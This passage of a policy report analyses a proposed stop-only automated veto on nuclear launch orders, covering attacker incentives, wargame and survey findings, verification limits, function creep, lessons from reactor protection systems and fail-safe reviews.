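| The attacker believes that | Flag | Short hold | Block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The veto can interrupt retaliation | Only if it persuades people to wait | Yes, for minutes | Yes |
| The attacker can trigger or confuse it at the right moment | Possible | Possible | Possible |
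| The defender cannot lift the stop in time | There is no stop to lift | Only if minutes are decisive | Yes, if the people who can lift it are dead or out of reach |
| The stop also covers weapons that survive the strike | No | Only until the hold ends, if the order then goes out | Yes, if it acts on the order itself |
| Striking is better than waiting | Rarely | Mainly if the strike would also destroy the command system | More often, especially in a crisis |

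A demand for reconfirmation is similar to a short hold while the president is alive and in contact. If an attack kills the president before the second confirmation, the demand blocks nuclear use until a successor takes over.

Let r be the chance of devastating retaliation without the veto, and k the chance that the veto prevents it. The attacker then faces

chance of retaliation = r × (1 − k)

In an invented example, r is 95 per cent, and the attacker considers retaliation 100 times as bad as a successful strike is good. In calm times, a strike is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below about 1 per cent, so k must be at least about 99 per cent. If the attacker thinks each of the first four beliefs in the table is 80 per cent likely to be true, given the ones before it, k is only about 41 per cent.

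In a crisis, waiting is dangerous too. Suppose the attacker sees a 60 per cent chance that the other side is about to strike, and expects the same damage from that strike as from retaliation. Striking first then looks safer if the chance of retaliation is below 60 per cent, so k only has to exceed about 37 per cent. A possible weakness that would not tempt anyone to attack in peacetime could therefore tip the decision in a crisis.

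The US government has used similar reasoning against lowering the alert rates of its nuclear forces. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*, concluded that doing so could give an adversary an incentive to attack before the forces were back on alert. This reasoning applies less to a short hold, which begins only after a launch order and can end in minutes, than to a block that takes a long time to lift.

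Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command nodes make a network more efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A single veto in the command centre would be such a node. Installing the veto at many sites would remove the single target but give an attacker more equipment to probe.

### How players behaved in a wargame

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested parts of this chain with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong rival. The researchers randomly gave each team a way to launch cyberattacks on the rival's NC3, a weakness in its own NC3, both, or neither.

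Teams that feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that could attack the rival's network, because overconfidence in that ability encouraged them to plan more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. In a later summary, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack in one scenario.

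The game therefore supports the fear that an attacker who thinks it has found a flaw in a veto would take more risks. It gives less support to the fear that the defender would strike first out of weakness. But the players dealt with flaws in command networks in general, and none faced a machine that could block retaliation.

Teams with a weakness of their own were more likely to automate launches or to give lower commanders advance authority to launch. Schneider and colleagues link both responses to a higher risk of accidental nuclear use. A government worried about its veto might respond the same way, or add bypasses that also weaken the system from within.

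Compensating for a veto by giving more commanders the ability to launch could add more risk than the veto removes. In the earlier invented example, a good veto lowered the rate of mistaken launches from 0.001 to 0.0002 a year. If the government gives ten commanders the ability to launch, and each has a one in 10,000 chance a year of launching without a valid order, unauthorised launches rise by about 0.001 a year. That is more than the 0.0008 mistaken launches a year that the veto prevents.

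### Would submarines or a human override remove the incentive?

Submarines at sea can wait out a short hold, and they can still retaliate if a block applies only to missiles in silos. In those cases, the usual argument that an attacker gains nothing by stopping a launch for a few minutes is convincing. It fails if the veto blocks the president's order, because submarines that never receive an order cannot retaliate, however well hidden they are. A state that relies on this argument needs a veto that cannot cut its submarines off from orders for long.

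The reply also assumes that the submarines will stay hidden. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* warns that AI combined with better sensors might help an adversary find them. Horowitz is more sceptical, because underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, and tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors.

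Horowitz expects nuclear states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than others by automation that speeds up retaliation. These states would have the strongest reasons to reject a veto, even if the pressure to launch quickly also made them more likely to launch by mistake.

A human override helps if someone authorised to use it survives and can reach the system. If only the president can lift the stop, killing the president may keep it in place. Giving several people the override reduces that risk but weakens the veto. Suppose any of three officials can lift a stop, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of being reachable during an attack. At least one will be reachable 97 per cent of the time. But if all three are available during a false alarm, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly lifting the stop, at least one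 will do so 49 per cent of the time.

A forged override is less dangerous than a forged stop because it removes the protection against a mistaken launch but cannot start one. Designers can therefore make a stop easier to lift than to impose.

Another option is to make the veto lapse when sensors detect a nuclear explosion on the defender's territory. An attacker could then use the veto to delay retaliation only until the first warhead exploded. A false report of an explosion would disable the veto without launching anything. This design removes much of the incentive to attack the veto, provided that the sensors and their communication links survive and someone is left to order retaliation.

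### Should a government announce its veto?

A state that announces a veto may persuade others that it is less likely to launch by mistake, which would give them less reason to strike first out of fear of an accident. But they also learn from the announcement that a machine can interrupt the state's retaliation, and they may look for ways to trigger the veto.

A secret veto gives no such reassurance, but it can still stop mistaken launches. If a spy revealed it, an adversary might assume that it was stronger than it is, or that it was part of a hidden system for automated launch.

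Governments have reasons to mislead each other about such systems. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* warns that attacks on NC3 create rational incentives to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis. An attacker who has found a flaw in a veto has to hide it, or the defender will fix it. The defender wants to appear certain to retaliate, so it might falsely say the veto is switched off. Each side could then be overconfident for reasons the other cannot see.

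A defender might switch off a known veto to prevent sabotage from blocking retaliation, but the adversary might see this as preparation for a first strike. A government could reduce this danger by publishing a rule in peacetime for when the veto lapses, though a precise rule would also help an attacker plan.

Partial disclosure looks more sensible than full disclosure or complete secrecy. The government could say that it checks launch orders against independent warning data, and that the check can neither launch anything nor prevent retaliation after a confirmed nuclear explosion. It would keep the check's location, thresholds and override procedure secret. The announcement would be most believable if the system only flagged orders or held them briefly, since a government would have little to lose by admitting to that.

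### An experiment on automated nuclear threats

No published experiment appears to have tested how adversaries would react to a veto. Schwartz and Horowitz studied the opposite case, a threat that a computer would carry out. They theorize that a leader who hands a launch to a machine can no longer back down. This could make a threat more believable even when carrying it out would be irrational, much as a driver in a game of chicken gains an advantage by throwing away the steering wheel.

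The scenario was a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Participants all first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin telling NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. The threat involved either an ordinary human decision to launch or an AI system that would launch automatically. The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft anyway, and whether Britain should join in using them.

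In a September 2023 survey, 800 members of the British public each saw one of two explicit threats. Automation raised the average estimated chance of Russian nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and the estimated chance of an accidental launch by 13 points. It also raised the share strongly opposed to crossing the line from 11 to 20 per cent.

The first survey included an explicit statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. A second survey of about 1,060 people, in February 2024, omitted it. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

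In October 2024 the researchers put the second version to 117 members of parliament, who each saw both explicit threats in random order.

| Average answer from the members of parliament | Vague warning | Explicit threat | Explicit threat with automated launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3 per cent | 38.5 per cent | 39.1 per cent |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
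| Chance of accidental Russian nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3 per cent | 28.2 per cent |

Automation did not significantly change the politicians' estimates of how likely a nuclear attack or an accident was, but it made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters.

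The experiment does not show that a machine that can block a launch makes threats less believable, because it compared a human decision with an automated launch and neither version included a veto. The threat in the experiment was also made in support of a war of conquest, where many people doubt that a leader would use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz note that the threat to retaliate against a major nuclear attack on one's own country is already much more believable, so a short hold might hardly weaken it.

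The theory suggests that a veto would be a disadvantage for leaders who want to benefit from the risk of war. If people trusted the veto to prevent mistakes, a crisis would be less frightening, and the other side would feel less pressure to give in. Among the politicians, however, uncertainty about the machine seems to have encouraged caution, and an adversary unsure whether a veto would stop retaliation might be cautious too. The experiment is therefore a reason to test how people respond to vetoes, but not a basis for predicting the result.

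### Could another state check that the system only stops launches?

The researchers told their participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system's existence. Real governments would seldom be so certain. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, expect states to refuse to share a launch system's source code for fear that an enemy would find a weakness in it. A state with an automated veto would have the same fear. Spies and intercepted messages might help other governments test that state's claims about its veto, but would rarely prove or disprove them.

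Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that limits on AI in nuclear command are "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites could count silos and watch missile tests, but they cannot see software. Inspectors would have to examine the code running on a computer, and a determined state could disguise what that code was for. Even if the program they examined did what the state claimed, the state could replace it after they left.

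The one-way limit might be easier to inspect if it depended on wiring rather than code. Inspectors could check that a device's only output was a switch that interrupts launch messages. But they would need access to some of a state's most secret equipment, and they would learn where the veto device is, which is what an attacker most wants to know. They also could not confirm that no other computer could launch weapons.

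Frankel faced a similar problem with missiles destroyed in flight. Disarming the warhead would be the cheapest method, but the target country could not see that it had worked, so Frankel wanted an explosion that the target country's sensors could detect. A veto leaves no such evidence, because a missile it keeps in the silo looks the same as one that nobody ordered to launch.

The best proposals for building confidence do not depend on full verification. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that nuclear states publish declarations on their use of AI, share safety practices, and set up hotlines for incidents involving AI. It also recommends that reviews of nuclear fail-safes cover AI, and compares joint work on AI risks to past cooperation on coded locks. Horowitz likewise thinks the easiest measures would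 be to share technology or practices that improve safety but not capabilities, but says it is unclear how this would work technically.

Schwartz and Horowitz propose a treaty banning automated launch, with signatories also writing the ban into their own law. They accept that compliance might be impossible to verify, but argue that states would face greater consequences for cheating if they had made a formal public promise. Like the ban in the Senate committee's defense bill, the treaty could leave vetoes legal.

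These measures could make a state's claims more believable, especially if its laws, exercises and public statements were consistent over many years. They would not make an adversary certain enough to stake its survival on the one-way limit. Telling an adversary over a hotline that a machine has paused a launch would reveal that the president has already ordered one, and might provoke the attack that the hold was meant to avoid. It would be safer to call about a suspicious warning before anyone gives an order.

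## Does the stop-only limit survive when the system is built and used?

An adversary would struggle to verify that a veto system can only stop launches, and the government that owns the system could also be wrong about that. A device that cannot send a launch order can still influence when a launch happens and how large it is. People may also use the same equipment for other purposes later.

### When a hold ends in a launch

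In the formula at the start of this report, switching the veto off cannot start a launch because people still have to give the order (O) and carry it out (C). But a hold begins after the president has given the order, and crews trained to act on any valid message will almost certainly carry it out once the hold ends. The end of the hold is therefore the last event that decides whether the missiles launch.

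Suppose the president orders a launch six minutes into an alarm and the software holds the order for five minutes. At minute nine, officers discover that the alarm is false, but the president's line has dropped and nobody else may cancel the order. At minute 11 the hold ends and the order goes to the crews. If the president would have given the order anyway, the hold did no extra harm, because without it the same missiles would have launched five minutes earlier. But the hold caused the launch if the president gave the order only because there seemed to be time to cancel it.

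The machine has more power if its own finding ends the hold. Let E be the software's finding that an attack is real:

launch = O and C and E

If the president gives the order during the alarm, E is one more check. But a president who fears losing contact could give the order at the start of a crisis and leave it standing for days. The launch would then wait only for E, so software built to block launches would trigger one without any change to its code or wiring. The explosion sensors suggested earlier as a safeguard for Winnefeld's delayed order have the same weakness. They would act only as a block if the order lapsed within hours, but would become a trigger if it stood for a week.

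The Soviet Perimeter system, described earlier, is the nearest real case. Andersen's *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a version without the duty officers, in which the machine's findings alone would launch all the remaining missiles. In both versions, silence from the leadership moved the process towards launch. Under a hold that releases an order unless somebody objects, silence would also move the process towards launch, but only after a president had given the order.

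### When blocking one strike leads to another

In political science, a veto player is a person or body that must agree before a decision can be made, and an agenda setter decides which options the others can choose from. A machine that blocks some strikes and allows others has both roles.

For example, suppose a president believes a false alarm and prefers a limited strike to a large one, and a large one to none. The president orders the limited strike. The software checks each order against the book of prepared plans, and because officers drafted this one only minutes ago, it finds no match and blocks the order as a possible error. The president then orders the large strike, which is in the book, and the software allows it. If the designers preferred no strike to a limited one, and a limited one to a large one, their veto has produced the outcome they most wanted to avoid.

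The result depends on how the president ranks the options.

| What the machine blocks | President prefers limited, then large, then none | President prefers limited, then none, then large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Limited strike | Limited strike |
| Only the limited strike | Large strike | No strike |
| Only the large strike | Limited strike | Limited strike |
| Both strikes | No strike | No strike |

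The president always takes the best remaining option. Whoever decides what to block can therefore bring about any strike the president prefers to doing nothing, by blocking everything the president ranks above it. They cannot bring about a strike the president considers worse than doing nothing, because doing nothing is always possible. The stop-only limit keeps the machine from starting a nuclear war against the president's wishes, but the machine can still turn a limited strike into a large one by blocking the limited option.

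Let q be the chance that the president prefers the large strike to none. If the limited strike would do 10 units of harm and the large one 100, blocking only the limited strike changes the expected harm from 10 to 100 × q. The veto therefore increases the expected harm if q is above 10 per cent, which is easy to imagine when a president believes missiles are on their way.

Designers could require the software never to allow a strike if it would block a smaller one on the same evidence. A president whose order was blocked could then only move to a smaller strike or to none. Testers could check that the software follows this rule by running every prepared plan through it with the same warning data. However, "smaller" is hard to define. One warhead on a base near a city might kill more people than ten on remote silos, so counting warheads and counting deaths can rank strikes differently.

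A simpler design would have the software assess only the warning and ignore the plan, so that every launch order got the same answer. But the software could then no longer detect a plan aimed at the wrong country. Gaps in coverage can also influence a president's choices. If a veto were installed only at the silos, for instance, submarines would become the quickest way to carry out a blocked order.

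### When the veto catches an order to stop

The channel that carries launch orders also carries orders to end an attack and, in the US doctrine that Shanahan summarises, orders to destroy or disable weapons. Software that held every unusual message in this channel could delay any of these orders, including one to disable weapons that an enemy was about to capture.

Suppose a country plans a nuclear attack in two waves an hour apart. Ten minutes before the second wave, the governments agree to a ceasefire, and the president orders a halt from an aircraft. The order comes from an unusual place and contradicts one given less than an hour earlier, as a forgery might. If the software holds it for five minutes, only five remain for it to reach every submarine. If the software holds it for 15, the second wave launches. Delaying a suspicious order can therefore lead to more nuclear explosions when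 the order is a ceasefire, even though the same caution about a launch order leads to fewer.

A cancellation that comes after launch is useless because nobody can recall the missiles. In the early 1990s, an official US committee considered fitting nuclear weapons with devices that could destroy them after launch. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) lists five options that its study group assessed, but little is public about what the committee recommended. If a country installed such devices, its veto system would also have to let the destruct command through at once.

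Even if orders to cancel a strike were exempt from the veto, crews would still check their codes. A message that cancelled one strike and ordered another would have to be split in two, so that the cancellation could go out while the software checked the new strike order.

### How the machine's role could grow

A veto in the command center needs warning data, a copy of the president's order and a connection to the channel that carries it. Software that recommended strikes would use the same data, and software that ordered them would use the same channel.

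A stop-only system could lose that limit in small steps. At first the software only holds orders that lack radar confirmation. Officers then ask for a display of the attack probability it already calculates. Later it suggests plans, because it already compares them with the warning data. After an exercise in which the command center loses power, engineers let it forward held orders to an airborne command post. Each change solves a real problem, but the last one lets the machine send a launch order.

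The report on the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable calls this "function creep". One of its policy options is for agencies to create "firebreaks", which would prevent a support tool from being used for riskier decisions without new review, testing and authorisation. The federation offered this option for discussion, and individual participants did not necessarily endorse it. The report's examples of support tools include those for maintenance and sorting images. A launch veto would start much closer to the launch decision than these tools, leaving fewer steps at which anyone could object.

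In war games that Schneider and colleagues ran, teams with a weakness in their own NC3 were more likely to automate launches. This suggests that pressure to abandon the stop-only limit might come from such weaknesses. According to Andersen, players who feared losing command chose complete automation "with surprising regularity". Schneider told him that there is "a wishful thinking about this technology" among people who want to reduce uncertainty.

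The games are evidence of an impulse to automate, but they don't predict what a government would build. Players had little time, rarely explained how the automation would work, and faced a flaw that the designers had deliberately made severe. They also ranged from senior officials to students. But the players had no existing system to build on, while a leader with the same fear and an installed veto would already have a machine connected to the sensors and the order channel.

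Some people want automation even without a crisis. Andersen describes a 2019 article in which Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther argued that the United States should build its own dead hand, because new weapons leave a president too little time to decide. Andersen also suggests that leaders might let AI run nuclear command in a crisis if it had performed well for a decade or more. A veto could easily build a good record in peacetime, because with no real launch orders to judge, it would make no visible mistakes.

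Rivals could add to the pressure. A country like Russia could automate nuclear use, according to an article in War on the Rocks, and Andersen expects any country that puts AI into its command system to motivate others to do the same.

It is unclear which rules would stop an American veto from expanding. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal, then director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, as saying that the Pentagon appeared to have no standing guidance on whether and how to integrate AI into NC3. The classified annex to the president's June 2026 memorandum may have filled this gap.

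The extra connections carry a risk even if the machine's role never changes. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that more complex and entangled networks make inadvertent escalation more likely.

### Shutdown systems in power reactors

Nuclear power stations have long used automatic systems that stop a dangerous process, but these systems can also start other processes. Ordinary control systems keep a reactor's temperature and pressure within set limits, and a separate protection system shuts the reactor down if readings go too far outside them. The protection system also starts emergency cooling because the fuel can overheat, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*.

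The most useful feature of nuclear plant safety design for a launch veto is the separation of protection from control. The American rules, summarised in NRC's *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996), require that the failure of any single control component leave a protection system that still meets all its requirements. *Safety systems* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, is more specific. It tells inspectors to give a safety system no credit if one failure could both cause the emergency and disable the protection, unless the operator can show that the shared parts do no harm. By that standard, a veto that ran on the same computer as the warning display would get no credit for stopping mistaken orders caused by that computer.

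ONR also strongly prefers single-purpose safety systems. If a safety system shares components with another system, inspectors should normally assume that the safety system will fail about once in ten times it is needed, even when the other system could not have caused the emergency. Adding a recommendation function to a veto system would therefore weaken the case for trusting it as a veto.

Another of ONR's tests is whether the plant can run normally without the safety system. Officers could apply this test to a launch veto by disconnecting the veto during exercises. If they could then no longer assess a warning or send a valid order, the veto would have become part of the launch process.

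Reactor operators also have to test protection systems while the plant is running, and the rules require enough spare channels to do this safely. Engineers could build a veto with several channels and use dummy messages to test whether each one can interrupt an order. Like the daily Minuteman test, this would check that the switch works, but not whether the software would interrupt the right orders.

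Rules for switching protection off apply well to launch vetoes. ONR uses "veto" to mean temporarily suspending a safety function, the reverse of its meaning here. It wants each suspension to be as short as possible, with a maximum time built into the equipment where practicable, and allows only one complete channel to be suspended at a time. NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* covers a separate guide on showing operators which safety systems are bypassed or out of order. Such rules would make it harder for commanders to leave an unwelcome launch veto switched off without anyone noticing.

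Two of the British rules conflict with a launch veto. ONR says that nobody should be able to override a system that shuts down a reactor. With a launch veto, however, leaders must be able to lift a false stop. ONR also says that a person should reset protection equipment after readings return to normal, rather than the equipment resetting itself. A hold that ends on a timer breaks this rule with good reason, because an attack may leave nobody to reset it.

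Reactors and nuclear forces differ most in what counts as safe. American rules require a reactor's protection system to fail into a safe state, or another state shown to be acceptable, if it loses power or its connections. A reactor is in such a state when the chain reaction has stopped and the fuel is cooled. ONR warns, however, that a device can be fail-safe only against a particular hazard. A seat belt buckle that jams shut protects a passenger in a collision but traps them if the car catches fire. Likewise, stopping a nuclear force protects against a mistaken launch but can prevent a response to a real attack.

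When a reactor shuts down by mistake, its owner usually loses money and electricity, and the state of its fuel does not depend on what a foreign government believes. But a nuclear force that cannot launch may prompt the attack it exists to deter. Stopping a launch halfway is even less safe, because an enemy that has already been hit may retaliate against the weapons still on the ground.

### Conditions for a stop-only design

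The cases above suggest eight conditions for a design that only stops launches. Several American agencies have the skills to check them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a common method for assessing AI risks, written by STRATCOM, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply the method. The proposal is about AI in general, but the same bodies could examine a veto.

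| Condition | Who could check it | Cost in positive control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The device can interrupt a launch message but has no physical means of writing, storing or sending one | NNSA engineers, by inspecting the wiring | It cannot pass on a valid order if the command center is destroyed |
| Every launch order lapses if it has not gone out within a fixed time | STRATCOM, with dummy orders | A president who expects to lose contact cannot leave a standing order |
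| A separate timer sets the maximum hold, and the software cannot extend or repeat it | STRATCOM and outside engineers, with dummy orders | A valid order may go out late by the full length of the hold |
| A written rule states what happens when the hold ends | Congress and an independent review panel | If orders lapse, an attack that kills the president may prevent retaliation |
| Orders to cancel, end or disable bypass the veto | Communications officers, in exercises | Almost none for launch orders, but a forged cancellation faces one check fewer |
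| The software never passes a strike if it would block a smaller one on the same evidence | Independent testers, using every prepared plan | It may stop a valid large strike that it would otherwise have passed |
| Named people can override the veto, and the device records each override | Auditors, after exercises and real alarms | Valid orders wait while officers reach one of these people |
| Nobody changes the device or its role without a new review | A panel that compares the installed version with the approved one | Known faults last longer, or the veto stays off until the review ends |

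STRATCOM should not be the only judge of the override, because the override would restrain its own forces. The people checking the override should also test it under realistic conditions. The federation's proposal recommends testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure.

The first condition is the easiest to inspect, but it does not prevent the standing-order problem, which can arise without new wiring, so orders also need a time limit. The limit would have to be a few hours if a government adopted Winnefeld's delayed response, and minutes if it did not. Under either limit, an order that a president gave on Monday would expire before a sensor could complete it on Thursday.

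Deciding what happens when a hold ends is the hardest choice, because both automatic defaults have the dangers described earlier. An officer could decide instead, with a second command post taking over if the first did not respond. This would keep a person in charge of the last step but give that officer some of the president's authority. The system would still need a default in case neither post replied.

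The condition on changes should cover retraining, new data feeds and new displays for the president, as well as new code. ONR describes the process of changing a safety system as a significant threat to its integrity. Retraining a learned system can alter its decisions even if engineers leave the rest of the program alone, so a new review should follow.

A veto that met all eight conditions would be close to a switch with a timer, much more limited than an AI guardian of the nuclear forces. Software would control the switch, check the warning, and show officers why it had stopped an order.

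### Fail-safe reviews

Governments can already check nuclear safeguards through fail-safe reviews. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* describes these as periodic, comprehensive examinations of a state's nuclear weapon systems, which look for weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. A state can conduct one without negotiating with anyone, so it could test its own veto without showing a rival where the device is.

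The United States completed its first such review in 1992, through a committee set up by Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and chaired by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. According to NTI, the committee protected its independence by hearing from experts outside government, using red teams (people who try to defeat a system) and considering dissenting views. There is strong evidence that the Pentagon followed the committee's advice when it added coded locks to submarine missiles. An independent review can therefore lead a military to accept a new block on launch, at least one that a valid launch order can unlock.

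Congress required a second review in its defense act for fiscal 2022. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, it was meant to find safeguards against not only unauthorised use but also mistaken use, including use caused by a false warning of attack. The review ended in 2024, and Congress received a briefing on it.

A gap of 32 years between reviews is far too long for software. A program updated every three months would go through 128 versions in that time, so a reviewer who approved the first would know little about the last. Secrecy is another limit, since large parts of the 1992 report are still classified and little is public about what happened to most of its advice. Outsiders would probably not learn whether a panel had found that a veto could do more than stop launches, so members of Congress with access to the classified findings would have to follow up on them.

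AI also makes the reviews harder. In September 2026, Isabelle Williams argued in NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. These assumptions fit a simple timer and switch fairly well, but not a machine-learning system that processes intelligence and evaluates a president's order.

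Reviewers would need to trace what a veto is connected to and who relies on it, and measure how often it is right. They should repeat this after any serious crisis, because commanders may have modified the system in a hurry and left the changes in place.
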